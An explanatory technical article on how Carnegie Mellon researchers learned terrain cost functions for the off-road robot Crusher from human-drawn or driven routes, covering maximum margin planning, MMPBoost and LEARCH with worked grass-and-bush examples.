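# Learning terrain cost maps for off-road robots from human driving demonstrations

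## Why off-road robots need terrain costs, and how engineers set them before 2006

A terrain cost map is a grid in which each cell holds a positive number for how undesirable it is to drive there. Off-road robots choose their routes with a search program that finds the way to the goal with the lowest total. Engineers traditionally wrote the rule that sets these numbers, called the cost function, by hand and adjusted it until the vehicle drove acceptably. Between 2006 and 2012, a group at Carnegie Mellon University developed methods for inferring the rule from routes that people drew or drove. Most of that work ran on Crusher, a six-wheeled unmanned vehicle weighing about six tonnes, and was funded by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense.

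### From sensor data to a route

In an autonomous off-road vehicle, onboard perception software turns camera images and laser scans into terrain features for each cell of a grid, such as object height, vegetation density and surface colour. The planner searches for the route with the lowest total cost, so it needs a single number for each cell. The cost function computes that number from the cell's features. Silver, Bagnell and Stentz (2010), in *Learning from Demonstration for Autonomous Navigation in Complex Unstructured Terrain*, describe the cost function as the coupling between perception and planning. They argue that it has a large effect on the robot's behaviour, however good the perception and planning software is.

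The simplest way to describe terrain to a planner is to label each map cell as passable or impassable. The planner then looks for a short path through the passable cells. Some outdoor robots of the early 1990s worked this way, and the scheme is adequate where the ground holds only solid obstacles and clear space. Most natural terrain falls somewhere in between. A slope may be steep but climbable, a ditch shallow enough to cross slowly, or a rock small enough to drive over, and vegetation varies widely in height and thickness. Any single cutoff will misjudge some of this terrain. A vehicle that treats bushes as obstacles makes long detours around shrubs it could have flattened, while one that treats them as open ground drives into a thicket as readily as it crosses short grass.

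To see what graded costs add, suppose the goal lies 100 metres away across a meadow, with a belt of bushes 10 metres deep in between. The vehicle can go straight through the bushes, drive around them on the grass, or follow a dirt road that reaches the goal by a long loop. The distances and bush costs are made up, but the starting costs for road and grass come from Sofman (2010), *Online Learning Techniques for Improving Robot Navigation in Unfamiliar Domains*, a doctoral thesis from the same group. It puts Crusher's costs on a scale from 16 to 65,535, with road at 16 and grass at 48. Treating these as costs per metre gives the following totals.

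| Route | Grass 48, bush 150 | Grass 48, bush 250 | Grass 60, bush 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on: 90 m of grass, 10 m of bush | **5,820** | 6,820 | 6,900 |
| Round the bushes: 130 m of grass | 6,240 | **6,240** | 7,800 |
| By road: 420 m of road | 6,720 | 6,720 | **6,720** |

The vehicle pushes through bushes when their cost is 150 and goes around them when it is 250. In the last column, bushes are back at 150 and the road is still at 16, but the cost of grass has risen by a quarter, and the best route is now a road more than four times as long as the direct line. Someone who raised the cost of grass to fix a problem in one place could easily cause this detour in another. A yes-or-no map could never produce the road route, because it treats all open ground alike, so the best route is always the shortest open one.

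The example also shows that the choice of route depends on the ratios between costs, so multiplying every number in the table by ten would not change it. These ratios express preferences between terrains. As Sofman explains, if road has a cost of 16 and grass a cost of 48, a detour of up to three times the distance is worth making to stay on the road. Dense vegetation often received costs above 10,000, which kept the vehicle out of it except in extreme need.

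This makes a cost function much harder to specify than a set of labels. The engineer must now give each cell a number (a regression problem) instead of assigning it to one of two classes (a classification problem). Nobody can measure the right number, which depends on what the robot is supposed to achieve. Silver and colleagues list safety, distance, time, energy, staying out of sight and sensor coverage among the usual aims, and note that people generally want some mixture of them. For example, a robot might be meant to stay mostly safe but accept certain risks to shorten the trip. The cost function has to include the weights in that mixture, even though they are seldom written down.

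### Crusher and the UPI programme

Crusher belonged to a DARPA programme called UPI (UGCV-PerceptOR Integration). UGCV stands for "unmanned ground combat vehicle", and PerceptOR was an earlier DARPA programme on off-road perception. *Learning for Autonomous Navigation* (Bagnell, Bradley and colleagues, 2010) describes UPI's central problem as getting a robot through complex terrain safely and as quickly as possible, given a series of waypoints 0.2 to 2 kilometres apart. Because the waypoints are so far apart, the robot has to make nearly all the route decisions itself.

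The National Robotics Engineering Center (NREC), part of Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, built the vehicle. According to NREC's April 2006 brochure, *Crusher*, it weighed 13,200 pounds empty, could carry another 8,000, and reached 26 miles an hour. It could climb slopes of more than 40 degrees and steps of more than four feet, and cross trenches more than 80 inches wide. A steel skid plate protected the hull from boulders and tree stumps. Yes-or-no labels are of limited use for a machine this capable, because very little terrain is plainly impassable to it. Its planner mostly has to choose between things the vehicle could do but perhaps shouldn't.

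Crusher sensed its surroundings with cameras and ladar (laser range scanners). Sofman describes how the software divided the space around the vehicle into cubes 20 centimetres on a side, stacked ten high over each patch of ground. Each cube had features for colour and texture, taken from the camera images, and for the shape of the cloud of laser points inside it. Ground and walls give flat patterns, poles and power lines give linear ones, and bushes give diffuse, roughly spherical ones. The software also estimated where the ground surface lay, because what an object means for the vehicle depends on its height above the ground. A solid object at wheel height is probably a rock. A branch at the level of the sensors can disable the robot, while the same branch higher up may not touch it. The cost function then had to reduce each column of cubes to a single number for one cell of the cost map.

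Sofman estimated that onboard perception of this kind worked well only to about 15 metres. Beyond that, the laser points were too sparse for reliable features. A vehicle that relied on its own sensors would keep discovering obstacles too late when the next waypoint was several hundred metres away. Sofman shows a path on which a large robot lost much time in heavy vegetation for this reason and at one point needed human intervention. So the team also made prior maps, which are cost maps computed before the drive from satellite or aerial data. Greyscale imagery at one-metre resolution and elevation data at 10 to 30 metres already existed for most of the world, and a team could order finer data for a particular site.

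Before each site's costs could be learned, engineers built the prior maps from separate components. Silver, Sofman and colleagues (2006), in *Experimental Analysis of Overhead Data Processing To Support Long Range Navigation*, combined a trained classifier, which sorted the terrain into types, with a prediction of vehicle mobility from the shape of the ground, and tested the result over more than 50 kilometres of autonomous driving. According to Sofman, a person gave each terrain type a cost, chosen so that the map would imitate the onboard system's behaviour. A separate calculation estimated the vehicle's roll, pitch and ground clearance at each spot and converted them into a second cost. The map used the sum of the two.

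During a drive, Crusher's software continuously merged the prior map with the costs from onboard perception. The planner used the merged map, so it could plan all the way to the goal, over ground Crusher had not yet seen. But the two cost functions, which had entirely different inputs, had to assign matching costs to the same terrain. If the prior map assigned grass twice the onboard cost, every meadow would have a lower cost near the vehicle than farther away, and the route would bend because of this mismatch rather than any difference in the terrain.

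Crusher's route planner was Field D\*, an algorithm that Ferguson and Stentz (2005) set out in *The Field D\* Algorithm for Improved Path Planning and Replanning*. A conventional grid planner computes for each point *s* a path cost *g*(*s*), the lowest total cost of getting from there to the goal, out of the path costs of its neighbours:

*g*(*s*) = min over neighbours *s′* of [ *c*(*s*, *s′*) + *g*(*s′*) ]

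Here *c*(*s*, *s′*) is the cost of the step from *s* to *s′*. Because each step runs from one grid point to an adjacent one, the robot can head only in multiples of 45 degrees, and its path can be up to 8 per cent longer than a straight line even on open ground. Field D\* lets the path leave a cell at any point on the cell's boundary. It estimates the path cost at that point by interpolating between the two nearest corners. At a fraction *y* of the way from corner *s₁* to corner *s₂*, the estimate is *y*·*g*(*s₂*) + (1 − *y*)·*g*(*s₁*). Ferguson and Stentz acknowledge that the true path cost may not vary linearly between corners, but they report that the approximation works well in practice. When the costs of some cells change, the algorithm repairs its previous solution, so it doesn't have to start again with every new scan.

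Planning a route on a grid doesn't account for how a six-tonne vehicle turns, so a second, local planner handled the next few metres. It was a variant of an older system called RANGER. It considered short manoeuvres that Crusher could perform and used Field D\* to find the way from the end of each one to the goal. Crusher began the best manoeuvre, and the planner chose again a moment later. Both planners took the cost map as given, so errors in it directly affected how Crusher drove.

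### Tuning by hand

Silver and colleagues call the design of cost functions by hand one of the "black arts" of mobile robotics. Researchers rarely published details of how they set costs, and usually wrote little more than that they had constructed a function and tuned it until the robot performed well. In this process, an engineer writes a formula with adjustable parameters that computes a cost from terrain features, then tests the robot in the field or in simulation. When the robot makes a poor choice, the engineer changes a parameter and runs it again.

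Setting costs by hand might be tolerable with two or three features per cell, but complex terrain calls for dozens, and for many of them nobody can say whether they should raise or lower the cost. Silver and colleagues give the example of ground with a strong blue tint, which could be more or less dangerous than other ground. They compare the work to solving a high-dimensional optimisation problem by hand, taking small steps in whatever direction seems to help at the moment and checking each one with a test drive. It also requires close knowledge of both the perception system and the planner, which few team members have.

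It is also hard to know when to stop tuning. The vehicle's behaviour shows whether a cost function is good enough for the courses driven so far, but not how much better another function might do or whether this one will work at a new site. In practice, people stop when the improvements get small and they run out of patience. Developers of a working robot also constantly add, remove and modify features, and someone must redesign or retune the cost function after each change. On Crusher, this applied to both the prior maps and the onboard costs.

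Failures were hard to learn from, too. When a robot drives over something it should have avoided, the fault may lie in perception, the planner or the costs, and a hand-tuned cost function gives engineers no independent way to tell which. Stentz gave the trade journalist Courtney Howard two examples of purely perceptual failure, in which Crusher's sensors could not detect a ditch covered by vegetation or a rock in very tall grass. If the features of the overgrown ditch match those of an ordinary meadow, no cost function can give them different costs. An engineer who raises the cost of tall grass after such an accident will make the vehicle avoid harmless meadows.

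Early in Crusher's development, engineers set both kinds of cost by hand, which Silver and colleagues recall as "a large source of frustration". Silver (2010), in *Learning Preference Models for Autonomous Mobile Robots in Complex Domains*, says that manual methods typically miss the best result in all but the simplest circumstances. Both judgements come from people proposing a replacement, so they need checking against field trials. The complaint about having to retune costs, at least, follows from the software's structure, because a function's old parameters no longer apply when its inputs change.

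### Other ways around the problem

Engineers had tried to avoid hand-tuning before. Most of the objections below come from Silver and colleagues, who were again advocating a rival method, but they are largely logical points about what each approach leaves undone.

One approach was to simulate the physics, using the shape of the ground to predict how far the vehicle will tilt, or what forces it will suffer, on each patch. Someone must still decide how much a given tilt should cost, which may or may not be easier than setting costs from the original inputs. Alternatively, the simulation can estimate the probability that the vehicle fails on a patch, and the planner can use that probability as the cost. No one then has to choose any weights, but the robot can pursue only safety. It cannot accept a slight risk to save time or fuel, and it will hardly distinguish flat ground from gently sloping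 ground, or sparse low vegetation from sparse vegetation a little taller, because it would survive all of them. Both approaches also require accurate simulation from noisy sensor data, which is difficult.

Terrain classification was more popular. People who can't write a rule to separate bush from rock using laser statistics can still easily label examples of each, and a program can learn the rule from those labels. The engineer then sets only a few costs, one per class, and the classes have meaningful names. Crusher's early prior maps used this method. But the class costs still need tuning, and the classes may not suit the purpose. Much of the work of classification may go into distinguishing two kinds of shrub that make no difference to a six-tonne vehicle, while a very rare confusion between soft vegetation and a rigid obstacle could wreck it. Classification accuracy is therefore a poor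 guide to how well the robot drives. Reducing dozens of features to a few classes also discards information, some of which may matter.

A variant took its labels from expert driving. It labeled the ground an expert drove on as traversable, and some versions labeled nearby ground the expert had not driven on as non-traversable. The non-traversable labels are clearly unreliable, since drivers pass up plenty of good ground because it lies in the wrong direction. Here too, even an accurate probability that ground is traversable does not indicate how preferable it is.

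Robots could also learn from their own experience, without human labels. Much of this work used near-to-far learning, in which a reliable short-range sensor supplies training data for a longer-range sensor that is harder to interpret. *Improving Robot Navigation Through Self-Supervised Online Learning* (Sofman, Lin and colleagues, 2006) applied it to overhead imagery. As the robot drives, onboard perception assigns costs to the ground close by. The software finds the same ground in the aerial image and adjusts a model that predicts cost from the image's appearance. The model then fills in costs for large areas the robot has never visited. Learning on site suits overhead imagery because a rule fitted to one site tends to fail at another where the season, light or vegetation is different. According to Sofman, near-to-far learning was also a crucial part of Stanford's winning entry in DARPA's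 Grand Challenge desert race, where it picked out unpaved road at a distance.

Near-to-far learning still requires someone to set the short-range costs correctly, because it copies them outward. If the onboard cost function assigns too high a cost to grass, the long-range model will learn to do the same across the whole map. Silver and colleagues point out that the method makes the short-range costs more important, since they now serve as the ground truth.

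The other kind of learning from experience uses measurements taken as the vehicle drives, such as ride roughness, wheel slip and soil firmness. The software links these measurements to sensor data recorded moments earlier, when the same ground was still ahead, and so learns to predict them. Researchers returned to ride roughness as a source of costs after 2019. The predictions are useful terrain features, but they don't determine how much roughness to accept to save a minute. No single measurement captures everything that matters, either. A robot that learns only how fast it can go will rate two surfaces the same if both allow full speed, even if one is far more likely to damage it. Learning from experience which things are obstacles also requires the robot to hit some of them.

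The last alternative did not use terrain costs. ALVINN, which Dean Pomerleau described in 1989, used a neural network trained to imitate human driving by converting sensor input directly into a steering command. This approach draws on people's skill at driving. Its weakness, according to Silver and colleagues, is that the resulting system only reacts. It predicts what the driver would do at this instant without considering where the action will lead, so the current input must contain everything relevant to the decision. That can be enough for following a road, but it is poorly suited to a vehicle whose next waypoint is a kilometre away behind a wood, where the correct turn now may depend on a gully 300 metres ahead.

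ALVINN's source of data, human driving, was still attractive because of a claim that people are good at driving off-road but bad at explaining the preferences they drive by. The rest of the Carnegie Mellon work depends on this claim, which Silver and colleagues state as a premise and do not test. It is plausible, since it is hard to say how many metres of grass are worth one metre of bush. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) makes the same point more generally, and names driving among the tasks that people can demonstrate but find hard to program. If the claim holds, engineers should have been asking people for demonstrations instead of numbers. A driver who cannot give a number for bushes can still show a route around them, and a program could search for costs that would make the robot's own planner choose that route. The planner could still look ahead, and the driver would need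 to know how the robot ought to drive, but nothing about its software.

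## How a demonstrated route is turned into terrain costs: the algorithms of 2006 to 2009

Finding costs under which a planner would choose the driver's own route is an inverse reinforcement learning problem. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program infers a reward from observed good behaviour, instead of learning good behaviour from the rewards it receives. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) addressed this problem for Markov decision processes, models in which an agent moves from state to state by choosing actions and collects a reward at each step. On a robot's map, the states are the grid cells, the actions are moves to neighbouring cells, and the reward is the negative of the cost.

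### Why one route fits many cost functions

Assigning zero cost to every cell always solves the inverse problem, but the solution is useless because it makes every route optimal. Many other cost functions also fit the driver's route, since only the ratios between costs matter, and even these can often change considerably before the best route does. Ng and Russell described the full set of reward functions under which a given behaviour is optimal. A robot needs one function from that set that also works on terrain where nobody has given a demonstration.

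*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) assumes that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights. A route's total reward then depends only on its feature counts, which are the sums of each feature over the cells the route crosses. If a driver's route crosses 80 cells of grass, 5 of bush and 15 of road, any other route with the same counts earns the same reward, whatever the weights are. A robot that matches the counts therefore does as well as the driver, even if the driver's weights remain unknown.

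Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell (2009), in *Learning to Search*, object that an optimal route almost never has exactly the driver's counts, because drivers are rarely perfect optimisers and are not really acting in the robot's simplified model of the world. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm gets around this by mixing several ways of behaving and choosing among them at random at the start of each run. But infinitely many mixtures have the right counts, and they can lead to very different driving. A robot could match a driver's average amount of bush by avoiding bushes on half its trips and crossing twice as many on the other half, which is not what the driver did. (Maximum entropy learning, introduced in 2008, removed the ambiguity by selecting one particular probability distribution over behaviours.)

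### Maximum margin planning

The Carnegie Mellon group had a more direct aim, to make the planner reproduce the route itself. In *Maximum Margin Planning*, Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) required only that the cost function make the robot's planner behave like the driver, without assuming that the driver was minimising any cost. They designed the method to learn from examples on several maps at once, each with its own start and goal, because the learned costs were meant for new maps.

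Call the route that the person drew or drove the example path, *E*, and let *P* be any other path between the same two points. In the original, linear form of the method, the cost of a cell is a weighted sum of its terrain features. If *w* is the list of weights and *F*(*P*) the list of feature counts along *P*, the whole path costs *w*·*F*(*P*), which means each count multiplied by its weight and added up. The example path is the best one if

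*w*·*F*(*E*) ≤ *w*·*F*(*P*) for every path *P*

Setting all the weights to zero satisfies this, so the useless solution is still there. Maximum margin planning removes it by requiring the example path to win by a margin:

*w*·*F*(*E*) ≤ *w*·*F*(*P*) − *L*(*P*) for every path *P*

The term *L*(*P*) is the loss, which measures how much *P* differs from the example. In the simplest version, each cell of *P* adds 0 to the loss if it lies on the example path and 1 if it doesn't. A path that strays for a single cell only has to cost slightly more than the example, while one that takes a different route altogether has to cost much more. With zero weights, the left side is 0 and the right side is negative for any path that leaves the example, so the condition fails. (The 2010 preprint by Silver and colleagues prints the two values the wrong way round. Read literally, its formula would demand the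 widest margin over the paths most similar to the example.)

Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich got somewhat better results with a smoothed loss, which also counts paths near the demonstrated one as acceptable. This suits hand-drawn routes, because people don't draw lines accurately to the cell.

The margin means little while the weights can grow freely. If the example path is cheaper than its rivals by even a tiny amount, multiplying all the weights by a large enough number turns that amount into any margin required. The method therefore looks for the smallest weights that meet the condition, measured by the sum of their squares, ‖*w*‖². Sometimes no weights meet it, for instance because the driver took a slightly wasteful route. A slack variable, *ζ*, allows the condition to fail by some amount, for a price. For one example path, the problem is now:

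minimise *ζ* + (*λ*/2)‖*w*‖², subject to *w*·*F*(*E*) ≤ *w*·*F*(*P*) − *L*(*P*) + *ζ* for every path *P*

The constant *λ* sets how much keeping the weights small matters compared with meeting the condition. With several example paths, each has its own slack, and the objective uses the average slack.

This problem has far too many conditions to check one by one. On a grid of only 20 by 20 cells, more than 35 billion paths lead from one corner to the opposite one, even if every move goes right or up. But if the condition holds for the path with the smallest right-hand side, it holds for all of them, and the robot's planner can find that path. To find it, the algorithm subtracts the loss from the cost of each cell and runs the planner on the altered map. This lowers the cost of all the ground away from the example path during training, and the example path must still have the lowest total cost.

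At the best solution, the slack is exactly as large as the remaining violation, so the condition can move into the objective:

*O*(*w*) = *w*·*F*(*E*) − min over *P* of [ *w*·*F*(*P*) − *L*(*P*) ] + (*λ*/2)‖*w*‖²

The first two terms give the gap between the costs of the example path and the cheapest path on the altered map. The gap is never negative, because the example path is one of the candidates and has a loss of zero. The gap is also at least as large as the loss of *R*, the cheapest path on the unaltered map, which is the path the robot would take. The minimum cost on the altered map can't exceed *w*·*F*(*R*) − *L*(*R*), so the gap is at least *w*·*F*(*E*) − *w*·*F*(*R*) + *L*(*R*). Since *R* costs no more than *E*, this is at least *L*(*R*). An algorithm that shrinks the gap therefore limits how far the robot can depart from the example, at least on the training maps.

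The objective is convex, or bowl-shaped, so a search can't get stuck in a local dip. It does have creases, at the weights where the planner switches from one path to another, and the slope is undefined there. The algorithm therefore uses a subgradient, a generalised slope that exists even at a crease. If *Q* is the path that the planner currently finds on the altered map, a subgradient is

*g* = *F*(*E*) − *F*(*Q*) + *λw*

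and each round replaces *w* with *w* − *ηg*, where *η* is the step size. Apart from the term with *λ*, the correction is just the difference between two sets of feature counts. If the example path crosses more grass than the planned path, the weight on grass goes down. If the planned path crosses more bush, the weight on bush goes up. The planner then runs again with the new weights.

A correction can push some costs below zero, which planners such as A\* (a standard algorithm for finding the lowest-cost path on a grid) can't handle. Each crossing of a cell with negative cost would lower the path's total, so the lowest-cost plan could be to drive back and forth over it forever. After each round, the algorithm therefore projects the weights back to values that give every cell in the training maps a positive cost. It approximates this projection by repeatedly correcting the weights for the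 cell that violates the requirement most.

Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich prove that a small, constant step size quickly brings the weights near the best solution. Steps that shrink in proportion to 1/*t* in round *t* reach the best solution, but more slowly. Individual rounds can make the objective worse. The same update also works online, where the robot plans a path, sees the correct one and adjusts its weights before the next problem. If one set of weights fits all the problems with the full margin, the total loss over *n* problems grows no faster than √(*n*(1 + ln *n*)), so the average loss per problem tends towards zero.

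Engineers can still add their own knowledge to a cost function learned from demonstrations. The same paper suggests pulling the weights towards a prior estimate instead of zero, marking certain cells as especially bad in the loss, or requiring one kind of terrain to cost at least twice as much as another.

### A worked example with grass and bushes

Suppose a person draws an example path through 10 cells of grass, around some bushes. A shortcut between the same two points crosses 4 cells of grass and 2 of bush. The only features are whether a cell is grass or bush, so the example path has feature counts (10, 0) and the shortcut has (4, 2). To keep the numbers small, each cell of the shortcut adds 0.05 to the margin instead of 1, for a total of 0.3. We also leave out the term with *λ*. Both weights start at 1.

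| Weights (grass, bush) | Example path | Shortcut | Shortcut minus margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 10.0 | 6.0 | 5.7 |
| (0.4, 1.2) | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| (0.1, 1.3) | 1.0 | 3.0 | 2.7 |

With equal weights, the planner takes the shortcut because it is shorter. The difference in feature counts is (10 − 4, 0 − 2) = (6, −2). A step of 0.1 lowers the weight on grass by 0.6 and raises the weight on bush by 0.2, which gives the second row. Both paths now have a cost of 4.0. Without a margin, the algorithm could stop here, and the slightest change in the map would decide which path the robot took. With the margin, the shortcut's cost in training is only 3.7, so learning continues. A second step of 0.05, using the same difference, gives the third row. The example path now has the lower cost even with the margin, so the planner chooses it, the two sets of counts are equal, and the corrections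 stop.

If the second step had also been 0.1, the weight on grass would have fallen to −0.2, and the projection would have had to bring it back above zero.

The example path avoids 2 cells of bush by crossing 6 extra cells of grass, so, margin aside, it shows only that a cell of bush costs at least three times as much as a cell of grass. The final weights have a ratio of 13 because of the chosen starting weights and step sizes, but a ratio of 4 or 40 would fit the drawing equally well. A second example could narrow the range. If the same person drove straight through 2 cells of bush where going around meant 12 extra cells of grass, a cell of bush could cost at most six times as much as a cell of grass. The weights (0.1, 1.3) would fail on this second example, and the algorithm would correct them.

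### Roads or cover from the same imagery

Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich tested whether different examples would produce different behaviour on identical terrain. They took the features from one overhead satellite image, which they had divided into five colour classes, and added blurred copies of these classes to give each cell some information about its surroundings. Each of the two trials used a single training example, one following a road and the other keeping to the trees. Ratliff, Bagnell and colleagues' project page, *Maximum Margin Planning (MMP)*, describes an example of the second kind as a path that quickly leaves the road for thick vegetation and approaches the goal under cover.

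The group then ran A\* on the learned cost maps of a separate region not used in training. The planner followed the road when the costs were learned from the road example and kept to the trees when they were learned from the cover example. The features were the same in both trials, so the difference could only come from the examples. A cost map learned this way records what the person who drew the path seemed to want rather than how difficult the ground is to drive on. A road is just as easy to drive on when the vehicle can be seen. This makes the method flexible, but it also means a demonstrator who follows roads out of habit will teach the robot to prefer roads.

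The evidence from this test is modest, because each behaviour had one training example and the only results were pictures of the new region, without a score. A second experiment in the same paper included comparisons and used laser scans taken from a helicopter over a built-up area with grass and roads. The example paths kept to the roads. The planner often matched the teacher's path on ground not used in training. Where it didn't, it still generally used the roads and avoided buildings and grass.

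The group tried two simpler methods on the same data. One was a classifier that used the current cell's features and the distance and direction to the goal to predict which neighbouring cell the teacher would enter next. It was right 70 to 85 per cent of the time, but its paths matched the teacher's poorly because single-step errors add up quickly over a long route. If each prediction is right 85 per cent of the time and errors are independent, the chance of getting 20 in a row right is about 4 per cent. Maximum margin planning avoids this problem because the planner always returns a complete path to the goal, and the learning compares whole paths.

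In the other method, a trainer labelled regions of the map as having low, medium or high cost, and a regression program learned costs from these labels. The trainer had expert knowledge of the planner, went through several rounds of trial and adjustment, and had seen the cost maps that maximum margin planning had already produced. The resulting maps looked right, but the planner performed significantly worse with them than with the maps learned from paths. A plausible map is evidently not enough, because the route depends on ratios between costs, which are hard to judge by eye. The inventors of the winning method made these comparisons, which cover one site. Still, the results support the view that people can show a route more reliably than they can assign costs, at least when the test is whether the planner reproduces their route.

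### Beyond weighted sums

A weighted sum of features is a very restricted cost function. Suppose the only feature is the brightness of an aerial photograph, and the road is brighter than the forest but darker than bare rock. No single weight on brightness can give the road a lower cost than both. An engineer could add a feature that picks out medium brightness, but would then have to work out which features the planner needs, which brings back much of the manual work.

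*Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning* (Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues, 2006) introduced MMPBoost, a method that constructs new features itself. It first fits the best weights it can find for the existing features. If the planner still departs from the example path, MMPBoost labels the cells along the planned path positive and those along the example path negative, then trains a classifier to tell them apart. It applies the classifier to every cell of every training map and adds the output as a new feature. The next fit can use this feature to raise the cost of ground that resembles the mistaken path.

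The test inputs were a greyscale overhead image, five blurred copies of it, and a constant. The best weighted sum of these inputs gave almost the same high cost everywhere, so the planner drove nearly straight to the goal. MMPBoost, using small decision trees as classifiers, did much better on a region held out of the training. The first feature it constructed was largely a road detector, although nobody had labelled a road. The teacher's paths had mostly followed roads and the planner's had not, so a classifier separating the two had to find roads. MMPBoost also outperformed the linear method when the linear method had extra features that people had designed for this imagery.

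### LEARCH

MMPBoost still fits a complete set of weights in every round and projects them to keep the costs positive. The group's next algorithm, LEARCH (short for "learning to search"), does neither. In *Learning to Search*, Ratliff and colleagues say that it is simpler than MMPBoost, reliably converges faster, and tends to reach better solutions.

LEARCH allows the cost function *C* to be any function of a cell's features. Apart from the term for small weights, the objective is the same as before:

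*O*[*C*] = (total cost of *E*) − min over *P* of [ (total cost of *P*) − *L*(*P*) ]

Slightly raising the cost of one combination of features, such as green ground with low vegetation and a gentle slope, raises the cost of any path that crosses such ground. The cost of the example path and that of the planned path each rise in proportion to the number of cells on the path with that combination, called the visitation count. The cost of a combination should therefore go up if the planned path visits it more often than the example path does, and down if the planned path visits it less often.

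Changing the costs of exactly those combinations would be useless on new ground. With dozens of continuous features, hardly any two cells are identical, so the algorithm would memorise the training paths and learn nothing about other terrain. LEARCH instead treats the desired changes as data for a regression, which produces a smooth or simple rule covering similar cells as well. Each round has five steps:

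1. Compute the cost of every cell in the training maps with the current cost function. In the first round, every cell costs 1.
2. Subtract the loss away from each example path, and run the planner from its start to its goal.
3. For each combination of features that occurs on the paths, subtract the visitation count of the example paths from that of the planned paths.
4. Train a regression program on the results. The target is +1 where the difference is positive and −1 where it is negative, and the size of the difference sets how much that data point matters.
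5. Multiply the old cost function by *e* raised to the power *ηR*, where *R* is the function that the regression produced and *η* is the step size.

The fifth step keeps the costs positive. An ordinary gradient step would add *ηR* to the cost, which could make it negative. LEARCH instead adds *ηR* to the logarithm of the cost, so the cost stays above zero however often the algorithm lowers it.

In the grass-and-bush example, with a step size of 0.5, the planner takes the shortcut in the first round. It visits 4 cells of grass against the example path's 10, a difference of −6, and 2 cells of bush against none, a difference of +2. The target is therefore −1 for grass, with a weight of 6, and +1 for bush, with a weight of 2. A regression that can separate grass from bush meets both targets exactly. The cost of grass becomes *e*^−0.5, or 0.61, and that of bush *e*^0.5, or 1.65. The example path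 now costs 6.07 and the shortcut 5.72, so the planner still takes the shortcut. The second round multiplies the costs by the same factors again, leaving grass at 0.37 and bush at 2.72. The example path then costs 3.68 and the shortcut 6.91. Even after subtracting the margin of 0.3, the shortcut costs much more than the example path, and the learning stops.

LEARCH ends with a bush-to-grass cost ratio of about 7.4, while the linear method ended with 13. Both reproduce the drawn path, which again shows that a single path constrains the costs only loosely.

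The weights of 6 and 2 made no difference here because the regression could meet both targets. They matter when it cannot, for example because some grass and some bushes produce similar sensor readings. An unnecessarily long example path then biases the regression towards lowering costs. The group later corrected this bias with balanced weighting.

Multiplication also helps LEARCH cover a wide range of costs. The highest cost on Crusher's scale was about 4,100 times the lowest, but the logarithm of the cost only has to rise by 8.3 to span that range. *Learning to Search* tests how much this matters by using linear functions for *R*. This makes the logarithm of the cost a weighted sum of the features, so the method differs from the original linear one only in how it turns that sum into a cost. On blurred copies of a greyscale satellite image, the linear method again produced a nearly flat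 map and the shortest route. In only six rounds, the logarithmic version found a cost map that reproduced the expert's behaviour on a region it had not trained on. In a more realistic test with colour, texture and several spectral bands, it also had a clearly lower validation loss, meaning that its routes were closer to example paths held out of training.

Much of the earlier failure on greyscale images probably came from the narrow range of costs that a plain weighted sum could produce, because the logarithmic version succeeded with very similar inputs and no constructed features. This qualifies the explanation given by Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues, who had attributed the failure to a lack of expressive features.

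LEARCH has weaker theoretical support than the linear method. Ratliff and colleagues prove that a sufficiently small update always improves the objective if the regression reproduces the desired changes exactly, but a real regression only approximates them. *Learning to Search* also leaves open when LEARCH should be expected to outperform other methods. The algorithm has no explicit term that favours simple cost functions, so users must prevent overfitting by keeping the regressions simple and limiting the number of rounds. Held-out example paths give them a measurable basis for deciding when to stop, which hand-tuning lacked.

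LEARCH resembles the older practice of labelling the ground an expert drove on as good and the ground nearby as bad. But Silver and colleagues point out that LEARCH raises the cost of ground only where the planner's route crosses it and the expert's does not, so ground is not penalized merely for lying beside the expert's route. The algorithm also lowers costs along the expert's path only until the planner chooses that path, so a short stretch of bad ground can keep a high cost if the expert had to cross it.

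### Learned features

A cost function made of many regressions is slow to compute, because the robot has to evaluate all of them for every cell. This is a serious problem for onboard perception, where new data arrive continuously, but it hardly matters for a satellite map, which needs to be processed only once before the drive. Linear functions avoid the problem because any number of them add up to a single linear function, so the cost takes no longer to compute after 100 rounds than after one. But with only linear functions, LEARCH loses most of the flexibility the group had developed it for.

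As a compromise, they used linear regressions as long as the objective kept improving. When progress stopped, LEARCH ran one simple non-linear regression, such as a small decision tree, to separate terrain that the linear functions couldn't. It added the result as a new feature, as in MMPBoost, rather than directly to the logarithm of the cost, so later linear rounds could raise or lower its weight. A few such features were usually enough. When the group applied LEARCH to overhead data, fully non-linear regressions often did better on the training paths but worse on paths held out for validation. Linear functions with a handful of decision trees did well on both. Ratliff and colleagues note that engineers often arrived by hand at the same structure, a mostly linear formula with a few special cases.

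A later paper on a rival method, *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, criticises how MMPBoost chooses its features. The classifiers use only cells on the example path and the current best path, whereas the rival method uses the entire state space. A new feature might therefore separate the two paths well but have unwanted effects elsewhere. The objection applies equally to the regressions in LEARCH. If the training map also contained mud that neither path crossed, the training data would contain no information about mud, and its cost would depend on whether the regression treated it more like grass or more like bush.

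Repeated planning corrects some of these mistakes. If the regression gives mud too low a cost, the next round's planned routes will tend to cross it more often than the demonstrated routes do. The visitation counts will reflect this difference, and the cost of mud will rise. But if a type of terrain is absent from the training maps, or lies where no sensible route between the chosen end points would cross it, its cost remains a guess.

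### Counting cells the way the planner does

The visitation counts are correct only if they reflect how the planner adds up costs. A planner that allows diagonal moves usually multiplies a cell's cost by √2 when the path crosses it diagonally, because the distance is longer. Silver and colleagues therefore add √2 to the count for a diagonal crossing and 1 for a straight one. Without this weighting, the algorithm can change a cost in the wrong direction. Suppose the example path crosses 12 cells of grass in a straight line, while the planned path crosses 9 diagonally. The example path crosses more grass cells, so an unweighted count would lead the algorithm to lower the cost of grass. But the planned path travels farther on grass, 12.7 cell widths compared with 12, so the cost should go up.

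A Field D\* path can cover any distance up to √2 cell widths within one cell, and the count has to increase by exactly that distance.

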